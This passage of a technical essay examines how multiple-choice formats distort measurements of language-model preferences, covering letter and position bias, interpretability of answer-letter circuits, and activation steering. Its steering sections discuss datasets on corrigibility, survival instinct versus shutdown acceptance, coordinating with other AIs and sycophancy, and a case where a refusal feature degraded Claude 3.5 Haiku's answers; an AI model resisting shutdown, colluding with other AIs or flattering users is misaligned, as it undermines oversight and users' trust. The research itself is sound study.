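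The experiment's main finding still holds. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a constant position bias would have pulled these figures towards 50%. The evidence that models prefer their own writing to that of other models is much weaker. The pooled difference was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.046. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The re-analysis is by the head of a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. He declares this interest, and the re-analysis uses public data that others can check.

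### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

A more direct way to detect weak preferences is to include answer options that express them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, both in the abstract and through about 3,000 dilemmas whose available actions served different values. In one version, the models had to choose one side. In another, they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

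When the models could give these neutral answers in the abstract comparisons, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Gemma 3 4B answered "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases, while Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "Depends". In the dilemmas, the Llama models usually chose a side, but some Mistral models gave a neutral answer almost every time. If the models had been forced to choose, all of these neutral answers would have been replaced by choices that looked like preferences.

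The researchers then ranked the values for each model and measured how well the ranking from the abstract comparisons matched the one from the dilemmas. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means no relationship. When the models had to choose in both settings, the correlations varied widely. Allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons usually raised the correlations, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

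The rankings use only the answers in which a model chose a side. The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is therefore good evidence that many of Llama's forced answers obscured a more stable ranking. The later fall is harder to interpret because a model that gives mostly neutral answers leaves few choices from which to build a ranking, so a correlation near zero may reflect a shortage of data. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that is neutral 95% of the time still provides little data.

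"Equal" and "depends" also mean different things. A model that answers "depends" may firmly prefer truthfulness in court and privacy in a clinic. A model may also give a neutral answer as a cautious default, even if it would consistently choose the same side were the neutral options removed. The share of neutral answers therefore doesn't directly measure indifference.

These options could help test Mazeika and colleagues' explanation of the constant letter. An experimenter would find the pairs on which a model gives the same letter in both orders, then add "equal" as a possible answer. If the constant letter reflects indifference, the model should choose "equal" on most of these pairs and rarely on others. If it often chose one side instead, it probably had a weak preference that the constant letter didn't show. The experimenter would also have to vary the position of "equal", since its place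 in the list could affect the result.

### When a forced choice is informative

A forced choice is informative when the model selects the same content in both orders, by a margin much larger than its bias. If logits are available, the experimenter can measure both the content preference and the bias. Suppose the log-odds of choosing $x$ are 4.2 when it is option A and 2.8 when it is option B. The content preference is 3.5 and the bias is 0.7, so the bias would have to be more than five times as large to change the choice. With a commercial model that returns only letters, the experimenter has to use repeated draws instead. GPT-5.5's answers to the 18 dilemmas meet this standard well, because its letter changed every time the order did and its extremity was 0.95.

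The answer is much weaker evidence of a preference if the letter stays the same after the options are swapped, if the average is near 50%, or if the model often refuses. Asking more questions does not fix this, because a precise average over near-ties can still mostly reflect the order of the options. Even a large, stable margin applies only to the conditions tested. Before attributing the preference to the model in general, the experimenter should repeat the questions in other wordings and languages, and through any other program that people use to reach the model.

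When a choice is close, the experimenter can change the options until the model chooses the same content in both orders. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $3,000, which leaves its preference at that price unclear, but its answers at $1,000 and $10,000 show that it valued the car between those amounts under that prompt.

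## How the answer letter is produced inside the network

Swapping the options does not show how the model produces the letter. This matters most when the letter stays the same after a swap, because the model may have no preference, or it may have one that does not affect the letter. Researchers have tried to trace the process through the model's activations, mostly with factual questions and fairly small models.

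### Attention heads, probes and patching

The models in these studies are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers for every token in the prompt and update it layer by layer. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) to the vector. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLPs work on each token's vector separately. A head computes a query from the token it is updating and a key from every token up to that point. It gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys best match the query, and copies information from them. A head cannot use later tokens, so the vector at an option's letter cannot reflect the text that follows it.

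The vector at the last token determines the next token. Because each layer adds to it, the logit of a letter is a sum of contributions, apart from a rescaling step that affects them all:

$$u_A \approx \sum_c w_A \cdot o_c$$

Here $o_c$ is the rescaled output of component $c$ at the last token, and $w_A$ is the fixed vector that converts activations into a logit for "A". Researchers use this sum to find the heads and MLPs that raise one letter's logit above another's.

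Linear probes predict something, such as which option is correct, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, whether or not the model uses that information. Activation patching tests whether it does, by copying activations from one run into another. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a question whose correct answer is A, and check that it answers A.
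2. Move the correct text to B, run the model again, check that it answers B, and save the activations.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one activation with the saved activation from the same layer and token.
4. Record how the logits of A and B change, then repeat the test for other layers and components.

If the answer switches to B, the copied activation contained something that helps to determine the letter.

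### Reading the option before its letter

Wong and colleagues used both tools on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. They trained their probes on 90% of 2,365 school science questions, each with four options. They also used 100 questions that give an object's colour and then ask for it, so that the model needs no outside knowledge. Every prompt ended with "Answer: (".

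They first trained a probe on the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct. It worked better in later layers than in early ones. Without retraining, it also picked the correct colour every time in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen, so its predictions did not depend only on the vocabulary of science questions.

Another probe predicted which of the four options was correct from activations after the whole list. To test whether this probe was detecting the option's position or its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the texts in place. For example, if the letters ran C, A, D, B and the second text was correct, the right letter was A. They then scored the same probe's predictions against both the position and the letter.

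At the line break after the last option, the probe could still identify the correct place in the middle layers, but it could not identify the new letter in any layer. At the answer prompt, the probe identified the letter almost perfectly in the late layers but no longer identified the place. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models select an option shortly after reading the list, then bind it to a letter just before answering.

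*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting models, supports a similar account. It treats the correct answer's position and its letter as separate variables inside the model. Suppose one prompt labels its options A to D and lists the correct answer first, while another labels them Q, Z, R and X and lists the correct answer third. Copying only the position from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer C, while copying only the letter should make it answer R. The benchmark's experiments separated the two variables in many layers, using a method that learns which part of an activation to copy.

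Position bias and letter bias could therefore arise at different points, with position affecting which option the model selects and the letter affecting what it outputs for that option. Wong and colleagues measured neither bias, so this is a conjecture.

### What patching adds to the two-stage account

In the patching experiments, Wong and colleagues swapped either the letters or the texts of the correct option and one other option. They then copied activations from the original run, taken at the line breaks after these two options, into the run with the swap. They copied either the whole activation or only the part along the direction the correctness probe uses. The table shows how far this restored the logit of the original answer letter, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration.

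| What was copied, and to which option | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, same text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe direction, same letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole activation, same text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole activation, same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

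Any correctness score that the model uses would produce the results in the first two rows, whether or not it was tied to a letter. This explanation is simpler than that of Wong and colleagues, who take the rows to mean that the correctness signal is tied to the letter. Suppose "white" is correct and appears under A, with "grey" under B, and the experimenter swaps the texts. Copying the high score of "white" onto "white" changes almost nothing, because "white" already has a high score in the new prompt. Copying it onto "grey", which is now A, marks the wrong option as correct and so raises A.

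The third row is more informative about letters because only the letters are swapped, while the text and its place stay the same. Copying the whole activation from the same text restores the original letter almost fully in Llama and largely in Qwen. The activation at the end of an option therefore seems to contain that option's letter as well as its score. The models may link each letter to its text early on, even if they don't choose which letter to output until the end.

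The patching results give less support to the idea of an early decision. When Wong and colleagues copied the part of the activation that the four-way probe uses, it had a large effect only at the final bracket, and almost none at the line break after the last option or at the word "Answer". The model may keep a score for each option and compare the scores near the end, in which case a probe could calculate the early "winner" but the model would not use it. Alternatively, the early winner could influence the answer through directions that this probe misses. Overall, there is better evidence that the models evaluate the options early than that they choose one early.

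### Failures of symbol binding

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found signs of binding failure in Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% by letter, which is about chance, but 32% by the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. They also made a test that required no knowledge, only choosing the option that matched a given token. Of the three model sizes they tried, only the largest did better than chance.

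Wiegreffe and colleagues ran a similar check with colour questions. Every model they tested could answer "yellow" after a prompt that said corn was yellow, so a model that failed the lettered version must have had trouble with the format. Olmo 7B, an open model, went from near chance to near perfect on this test between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Many of the other models were almost perfect on it but much weaker on MMLU. Binding failure is therefore probably not the main source of error for a reasonably capable model with ordinary letters.

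When binding does fail, counterbalancing does not repair it. Suppose a model selects option $x$ with probability $s$ and outputs the letter of the selected option with probability $r$, otherwise giving the other letter. The probability that the letter points to $x$ is

$$sr + (1-s)(1-r).$$

If $s$ is 0.9 and $r$ is 0.8, the result is 0.74 in both orders, so averaging them still makes a strong preference look moderate. If binding is no better than chance, the result is 0.5 whatever the model selected. Swapping the options cannot reveal this problem because the answers favour neither letter, but the colour test can, and it takes little effort to run with the same labels and layout as a values questionnaire.

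### The heads that raise the letter

Only a few components are directly responsible for the letter. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, patching pointed to layer 24, and mainly to a single attention head there. In later layers, only one to four of the 32 heads had a noticeable effect on any answer letter. Some of these heads affected particular letters. The MLPs raised the scores of all the letters by similar amounts, so they had little effect on which one the model chose.

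Lieberum and colleagues found a similar concentration in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Of its 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total direct push towards the correct letter. The most important were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the letter of the correct option and raise its logit. These heads apparently depend on others that bring information from the correct option's text to the end of the prompt. The researchers also found "single letter" heads, which attend mostly to one fixed letter whichever option is correct.

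Single-letter heads need not cause letter bias, because other heads may balance a head that favours A. Lieberum and colleagues note that single-letter heads could even jointly select the right answer. The model would show a letter bias only if the heads' contributions failed to cancel.

Most of the Chinchilla MLPs that contributed to the answer strongly boosted one or two letters when those letters were correct, and did little or nothing for the others. If these uneven contributions do not cancel, an option's content will affect the answer more under some letters than under others. This would produce some of the leftover terms that Yu and colleagues add to the additive model.

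The same experiments give reason for caution about replacing A to D with unfamiliar labels, which may weaken a learned preference for "A" but also make binding harder. When Wiegreffe and colleagues used Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. The models switched to Q, Z, R and X only in later layers. In Chinchilla, a simplified version of the correct-letter heads worked as well as the original with ordinary letters but recovered only a third to a half of the effect with random ones.

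### The pull towards "A" in GPT-2

*Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) studied a much stronger letter bias in GPT-2, a family of small models that OpenAI released in 2019. Li and Gao used five sets of questions and kept only the questions whose correct answer was not A. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, still answered A on at least 97.6% of the questions in every set. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered A on between 17% and 98% of the questions, depending on the set.

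Li and Gao traced the bias towards "A" mainly to MLPs in the later layers. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, and the input determines how much of each vector it adds. They looked for vectors that made a large contribution and raised "A" well above the correct letter. In GPT-2 Large, one vector met these conditions in every set. The tokens it raised most were " A", "A" and " An". In GPT-2 Small, a vector that raised "A" also raised "The", "This", "There" and "It". This fits the suspicion of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that models favour "A" because English sentences often start with it. Some attention heads also contributed to the bias by giving more weight to "A" than to the correct letter.

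Li and Gao then edited the vectors and reported accuracies that were often close to 100%. Their formula subtracts the direction for "A" and adds eight times the direction for the correct letter, so the edit itself supplies information about the answer. In one set, every question had two options and B was always correct, so a model that answered B without reading the question would have scored 100%. The edits show that a single vector can control the letter, but they do not show that GPT-2 had selected the right option and answered wrongly only because of its bias.

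Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that such small edits may work because the letters' logits can be close together. In Olmo, the gaps between these logits were still small soon after the model learned the format, and widened as training continued.

### The argument against a single "correct answer" feature

A "feature" is a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent something recognisable. Lettered answers may come partly from a "correct answer" feature at the end of each option, with attention heads then fetching the letter of the option where that feature is strongest. The probes of Wong and colleagues support the existence of such a signal. This cannot be the only mechanism, because a model reads from left to right and so processes the earlier options before it has seen the later ones.

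Suppose a model is asked which of two hands wins at rock, paper, scissors, and the first option is "rock". The model cannot mark that option as correct at the end of the option, because it has not yet read whether the second is "paper" or "scissors". It also cannot do this when the question comes after the options. To answer such questions correctly, the model must compare the options using tokens that come after both.

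This argument does not rule out the feature in ordinary questions, where the model reads the question first and can judge each option separately. Activations at the end of the first option can encode something like a utility for that outcome, and Mazeika and colleagues could predict utilities from outcomes shown alone. But activations at that point cannot encode which of the two outcomes the model prefers, because it has not yet read the second. A probe for the choice itself therefore has to use activations from after the last option.

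### A refusal feature that changes the letter

*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model gave wrong letters for questions it could otherwise answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two options. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, which is close to chance and well above the near-zero score expected from a model that reliably gave the wrong letter.

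The attention heads that normally fetch the letter no longer reliably attended to the correct option. The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on that option in about 93% of the cases, so the model apparently still represented the facts. No late component reversed a correct choice.

Goel and colleagues traced this to how keys and queries interacted. Features for harmful content contributed to the keys, and a feature they call "refuse and redirect" contributed to the query. Together these lowered the heads' attention to the correct option, often so much that the wrong option received more. Steering against the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Making the wrong option look more harmful instead raised accuracy to 81%, but reducing the harm signal on the correct option did not consistently help, so the explanation is incomplete. The untuned base model scored 100% even with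 the harmful statements, which suggests that later training introduced the effect. The findings appeared in an informal research update, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them as preliminary.

Counterbalancing would not remove an effect of this kind, because the effect depends on the context and the content of the options. In a values questionnaire, one option might describe deception or violence and the other something harmless. If a harm signal reduced attention to the harmful option, it would do so whether that option was labelled A or B, and the effect would be included in the estimated content preference, $d$. The effect may come from reluctance to give a certain answer to a certain user rather than from a judgement that the option is worse, and we cannot tell which from the letter. It could still reasonably count as part of the model's preference, since avoiding harmful content is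 a real tendency.

### Letter and position as directions

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a position or a letter can correspond to a direction in activation space. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where the models put the correct answer. Llama models often favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Removing the letters increased the preference for the first position, so the letters did not cause the whole pattern.

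The researchers then trained probes on the wording of the question, before the model had written any options. The probes predicted the position of the correct answer better than guessing or always choosing the most common position. Tang and colleagues call this implicit planning, but the probes may have gained some of their accuracy by detecting the subject, because with ordinary prompts Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct placed its answers far more unevenly in history than in biology.

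To test for a causal effect, they took 200 questions for which this model had put the answer at A. They subtracted the average activation for answers at A from the average for answers at B, as researchers do for behaviour directions, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it wrote the question. At the best setting, this moved 22.2% of the answers to B, compared with about 8–10% for random directions of the same size. The direction therefore had a causal effect, but it also changed more than the answer's position. In one case, the question changed from asking about the world's largest desert to asking about its largest continent when the answer moved from A to B.

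Letter bias can also pass from one model to another. In subliminal learning, a student model trained on a teacher model's output picks up a preference of the teacher, even though the training data never visibly refer to it. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) found that a preference for an answer letter passed to the student in seven of eight models. The shift ranged from under 0.2 percentage points to about 10, which could reverse many close choices.

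In Qwen2.5 7B, the bias corresponded to a direction in the late layers, and steering along it changed the letter. Excluding tokens called divergence tokens from the training signal cut the shift to a quarter of its size, within the range of noise. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium had a clear internal direction for the bias that researchers could control, but its answers did not show the bias. The study concludes that testing a model's answers cannot rule out an inherited bias. Conversely, a letter direction found inside a model may have little influence on the letters the model gives.

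### From factual questions to judgements of value

The evidence for the two-stage account comes largely from questions that have one right answer, which the prompt sometimes states. In a close choice between two values, the model may not have chosen by the end of the last option, so a probe there would find no winner. The model might choose only when it has to output a letter, and the letter could then help determine the choice. Wong and colleagues also warn that the process may differ in larger models, in models trained differently, and when the prompt asks for an explanation. A model that reasons in writing may name its choice before it gives the letter, which leaves much less to compute at that point.

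The usual patching method also leaves out the most doubtful cases. Wiegreffe and colleagues could use only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, so its letter had to change when the correct text moved. A position lock, where the model gives the same letter regardless of content, fails this condition by definition. Their results therefore describe how a model produces a letter when it follows the content, but provide little evidence about position locks.

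A probe could help with those cases. An experimenter could train it on value questions where the model chooses the same content in both orders, using the position of the chosen option as the label, and then apply it to the locked questions. If the probe picked the same text in both orders, the model probably had a preference that its answer letter didn't reflect. If it picked the same position both times, position had probably influenced the selection itself. If the result was unclear, the model might be indifferent, or the probe might work badly on close choices because it was trained on clear ones.

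## Behaviour directions computed from lettered answers

Researchers also use lettered answers to find directions in a model's activations that correspond to behaviours such as sycophancy. They take the average difference between the activations when the model gives a sycophantic answer and when it gives an honest one, and use it to steer the model towards or away from sycophancy. But the two answers also have different letters, so the direction can reflect the letter as well as the behaviour.

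### How contrastive activation addition works

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced CAA with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Their questions have two options, one of which shows the behaviour. For corrigibility, which is a willingness to accept correction or change, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A consents and option B refuses. The method has five steps:

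1. Append the letter of the matching option, the one that shows the behaviour, to the question.
2. Make a second copy of the question that ends with the other letter.
3. Run the model on both copies and save the activation at the letter, at one chosen layer.
4. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over many questions.
5. When the model answers a new prompt, add a multiple of this average at the same layer, to every token after the user's prompt.

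In symbols, the direction is

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf{a}(q_i, c_i^{+}) - \mathbf{a}(q_i, c_i^{-})\right],$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation at the last token, $q_i$ is a question, and $c_i^{+}$ and $c_i^{-}$ are the letters of its matching and non-matching options.

The two copies share every token except the last, so Panickssery and colleagues expected the subtraction to cancel everything unrelated to the behaviour. Turner, one of the method's developers, says they chose the letter token because the model is then ready to explain the choice it just made. Llama 2 does tend to justify whichever letter the experimenter inserts. In one example, a Sikh user asks which of two statements the model agrees with. When the inserted letter was for the statement praising Sikh teachings, the model agreed with that statement. When it was the other letter, the model wrote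 that many paths can lead to spiritual fulfilment. The activation at the letter therefore probably carries some information about the chosen option, although the model can also draw on the option's text when processing later tokens.

The method needs little data and computing time. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 questions per behaviour, and each direction took less than five minutes to compute on one graphics processor. Steering worked best at layer 13 of the smaller model, which has 32 layers, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the larger one.

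### Results on letters and in free text

The table shows the smaller model's results with the direction subtracted, left out and added. The lettered columns give the average probability of the matching letter on 50 new questions. The free-text columns give GPT-4's average rating, from 0 to 10, of how strongly the model's replies showed the behaviour when the prompt listed no options.

| Behaviour | Letters, subtracted | Letters, unsteered | Letters, added | Text, subtracted | Text, unsteered | Text, added |
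|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
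| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Both measures are higher with the direction added than with it subtracted for all seven behaviours, though refusal's text rating moves by only 0.02. The sizes of the effects on the two measures don't match. Steering more than doubles the probability of the refusing letter but leaves the written replies unchanged. For immediate rewards, the text rating rises by over four points between subtraction and addition, but the effect on the letters is one of the smallest. Ranking the seven behaviours by effect size on each measure gives two rankings with a correlation of −0.07. Seven behaviours are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the refusal rating may be insensitive. Further training on refusing letters made the model choose the refusing letter on every test question but raised its text rating only to 5.34.

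The label "survival instinct" also appears to be reversed. GPT-4 was instructed to give high ratings to replies that accepted being shut down, and in a published example the model accepted being unplugged when the direction was added. Turner lists the direction as shutdown acceptance, and he warns that a direction's name does not guarantee that it produces the intended behaviour.

The free-text results are still the best evidence that these directions encode more than a letter, because a direction that encoded only the difference between "A" and "B" would have no obvious way to make a free-text reply more sycophantic. In a separate test that Turner describes, Anthropic's Claude 2 classified 8% of the smaller model's replies as sycophantic without steering, 22% with the sycophancy direction added and 1% with it subtracted. Training the model to give the sycophantic letter on the questions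 used to compute the direction raised the figure only to 12.5%.

### How the letter enters the direction

Turner notes that the direction is zero only if the model's activations are identical in the two contexts. The activations must differ, since "A" and "B" are different tokens. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, the points could always be separated by letter. They also separated by behaviour, but only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, the separation by behaviour appeared suddenly at layer 10.

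A short derivation shows how much of the letter can remain in the average. It assumes that letter and behaviour contribute to the activation separately and add up, much as letter bias and content preference did in the earlier model of logits. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the activation after "A" minus the activation after "B", with everything else equal. Let $\mathbf{b}$ be the activation for a matching answer minus that for a non-matching one. (Both are vectors, and unrelated to the quantities that shared these letters in earlier sections.) A pair whose matching answer is A gives a difference of $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{g}$, and a pair whose matching answer is B gives $\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{g}$. If $p$ is the share of pairs whose matching answer is A, the mean difference is

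$$\mathbf{v} = p(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{g}) + (1-p)(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{b} + (2p-1)\,\mathbf{g}.$$

Suppose $\mathbf{g}$ has length 10 and $\mathbf{b}$ has length 1. If 60% of the matching answers are A, the direction's letter component has length 2, twice that of its behaviour component.

Assigning the letters at random reduces this component but does not remove it. With $N$ pairs, the standard deviation of $2p-1$ is $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.05 for 400 pairs. The remaining letter component therefore typically has a length of about 0.5, half that of the behaviour component. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 10,000 pairs.

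Exact balancing is much less demanding. If the matching answer is A in exactly half of the pairs, a constant $\mathbf{g}$ cancels. Using every question in both orders is safer because it also cancels a gap that varies between questions, as long as each question's gap is the same in both orders. Yu and colleagues average over both orders when they compute contrasts between answer letters.

The lengths in this example are invented, and a vector's length is a poor guide to its effect. The experimenter measures $\mathbf{g}$ at a token where the letter has already appeared, but steering must act before the letter appears to change which one the model gives. Adding $\mathbf{g}$ at that earlier point might raise the logit of "A", lower it or do very little.

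### Principal components follow the larger difference

Some steering methods replace the mean difference with the first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Balancing the letters does not stop them from affecting this direction. With balanced letters, half of the differences are $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{g}$ and half are $\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{g}$. Their average is $\mathbf{b}$, and all the variation around it lies along $\mathbf{g}$. If the experimenter subtracts the average first, as is standard, the first principal component is the letter direction, however large $\mathbf{b}$ is.

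Without that subtraction, the component depends on the matrix

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{g})(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{g})^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{g})(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{g})^{\top} = \mathbf{b}\mathbf{b}^{\top} + \mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^{\top}.$$

If $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ are at right angles, the first component points along the longer one. In the example this is the letter vector $\mathbf{g}$, whose squared length is 100 times that of $\mathbf{b}$. Collecting more questions doesn't help, because the letter varies just as much in a large balanced set as in a small one. Averaging the two orders of each question before computing the component would remove $\mathbf{g}$.

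Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the methods on seven behaviours using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, taking every direction from the same layer. The table gives their results as the probability of the matching letter, averaged over the seven behaviours. An effective direction raises this probability when added and lowers it when subtracted.

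| Direction | Added (%) | Subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 71 | 23 |
| First component of the differences | 53 | 42 |
| First component of the activations | 53 | 45 |
| Weights of a trained classifier | 56 | 33 |

The mean difference has by far the largest effect. For refusal, adding or subtracting the first principal component of the activations gives nearly the same result (65% and 64%). Im and Li's plot for corrigibility shows that a principal component can fail because the matching and non-matching activations differ along a line nearly at right angles to it. Im and Li do not identify what the component represents. The answer letter is a plausible candidate, because it clearly separates the activations in the plots by Panickssery and colleagues.

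Two features of the experiment weaken this explanation. Im and Li scaled the principal components to a length of one and multiplied them by at most three, whereas the mean difference kept its natural length, so some of the components' weakness may come from their short length. When Im and Li tested free text, they computed new directions from full written answers without letters. The first component of the differences still had almost no useful effect, so letters cannot be the only reason it fails. In the same test, the mean difference did best on four behaviours and the classifier did best on the other three, by a wide margin on corrigibility.

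Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is optimal, meaning that it minimises the average squared distance between the matching activations and the shifted non-matching ones. This holds for any set of pairs, including one in which 60% of the matching answers are A. In that set, the optimal vector contains the letter component of length 2, because shifting towards "A" brings the activations closer on average. The theorem therefore does not establish whether a direction represents the behaviour.

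Panickssery et al. and Tan et al. both cite earlier work in which principal components and mean differences gave similar directions. That work was on sentiment, so its result may not hold for pairs of prompts that differ by an answer letter.

### Steerability across 40 datasets

Averages over a test set can hide questions on which steering backfires, so Tan and colleagues examined each question separately. They used 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Many of the questions ask whether the model would say a given statement, and offer "Yes" and "No" under the letters A and B. The researchers usually computed each direction from 400 questions and tested it on 500 others. They randomised the letters, and "Yes" and "No" where these appeared, and report that the possible arrangements were equally common.

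For each test question, they added the direction at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit difference in favour of the matching letter. The question's steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits these values. If the logit difference is −1.0 at a strength of −1, 0.5 without steering and 2.0 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 1.5. If the logit difference falls as the strength rises, the steerability is negative and steering has backfired.

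Steerability varied widely within every dataset and was negative for some questions, meaning that steering moved the model the wrong way. In several datasets, this happened for almost half of the inputs. A dataset about accepting a change to a neutral new goal had high steerability, with most questions close to the median. In the dataset about preferring immediate rewards, the questions formed two separate clusters. An average over the two clusters can look like a modest success even though steering reliably fails in one of them.

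Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), and Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The directions also carried over fairly well to prompts with added instructions, especially in Llama, so they are not random effects of a single prompt. But a distortion from the lettered format could carry over too, because the format stays the same.

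### Steerability bias

Tan and colleagues found that the letter of the answer matching the behaviour often predicted whether steering worked. The model was easier to steer towards the behaviour when the matching answer was B in the dataset about a neutral new goal, and when it was A in one about a model's awareness of being a language model. They call this steerability bias. They also found it with "Yes" and "No" answers, where steering was generally easier when the matching answer was "Yes".

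The effect is easy to express in terms of slopes. Suppose one unit of steering raises the matching answer by $\beta$ relative to the other answer, and also raises "A" by $\kappa$ relative to "B", whatever A stands for. The slope is then

$$\beta + \kappa \ \text{ when the matching answer is A}, \qquad \beta - \kappa \ \text{ when it is B}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.8$, the slopes are 1.3 and −0.3. Steering works well on half the questions and backfires on the other half, as in the worst datasets. If the slopes also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the letter explains $0.64/(0.64+0.36)$, or 64%, of the total variance. In the actual experiment, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" together explained a large part of the variance in some datasets and little in others.

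A model that is easier to steer towards one letter than the other does not necessarily have ordinary letter bias, which is present before any steering. A model could favour A heavily in its ordinary answers and still be equally easy to steer towards either letter, or it could have no letter bias and be much easier to steer towards B.

For the same reason, ordinary calibration does not help. A correction such as PriDe, estimated on the unsteered model, shifts the logit difference by the same amount at every steering strength, so the line moves up or down but its slope does not change. An experimenter could recover $\beta$ by estimating a new correction at each strength or by averaging the slopes over both orders. This would improve the measurement of the average effect, but the steered model would still respond unevenly to someone who asks a question in only one order.

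### A leftover letter component or an interaction

Balancing the training pairs should have prevented steerability bias if an excess of one letter were the only cause. One possible explanation is that the balance was imperfect and left a letter component in the direction. Another is that letter and behaviour interact, so that even a direction with no letter component could change the answer more when the matching option is under one letter than under another.

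A leftover component would explain why neither A nor B was consistently easier across the datasets, because its sign would vary by chance from one to the next. It could have a large effect despite being short, if the later layers are sensitive to it. But if the letters were split exactly equally, as Tan and colleagues report, a constant letter gap would cancel. Chance also cannot easily explain why "Yes" was generally easier than "No", since leftover components should favour each about equally often.

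Many of Chinchilla's MLPs favoured particular letters, which suggests how an interaction could arise, with the same signal about an option changing one letter's logit more than another's. On the two-stage account, this would happen at the binding stage. The behaviour direction might also overlap with a direction that raises one letter's logit. Adding the behaviour direction would then favour that letter, no matter how carefully the experimenter had balanced the pairs.

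The interaction seems more likely to be the main cause, given the reported balance and the tendency for "Yes", but Tan and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other. A researcher could do so by swapping the options in every training pair and computing the direction again. The share $p$ becomes $1-p$, so a leftover letter component changes sign while the behaviour component stays the same. If a dataset that was easier to steer towards B becomes easier to steer towards A, the letter component was responsible. If it is still easier to steer towards B, the network responds unevenly to the behaviour direction itself. Averaging the two directions removes the letter component.

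In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) offers a different explanation, that a single straight direction describes some behaviours poorly. He used 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions to their average, and when the matching and non-matching activations were well separated along the average direction.

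A large letter gap could produce the same relationship. Under the additive assumption with balanced letters, the cosine similarity between one pair's difference and the average (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) is

$$\frac{|\mathbf{b}|}{\sqrt{|\mathbf{b}|^2+|\mathbf{g}|^2}}.$$

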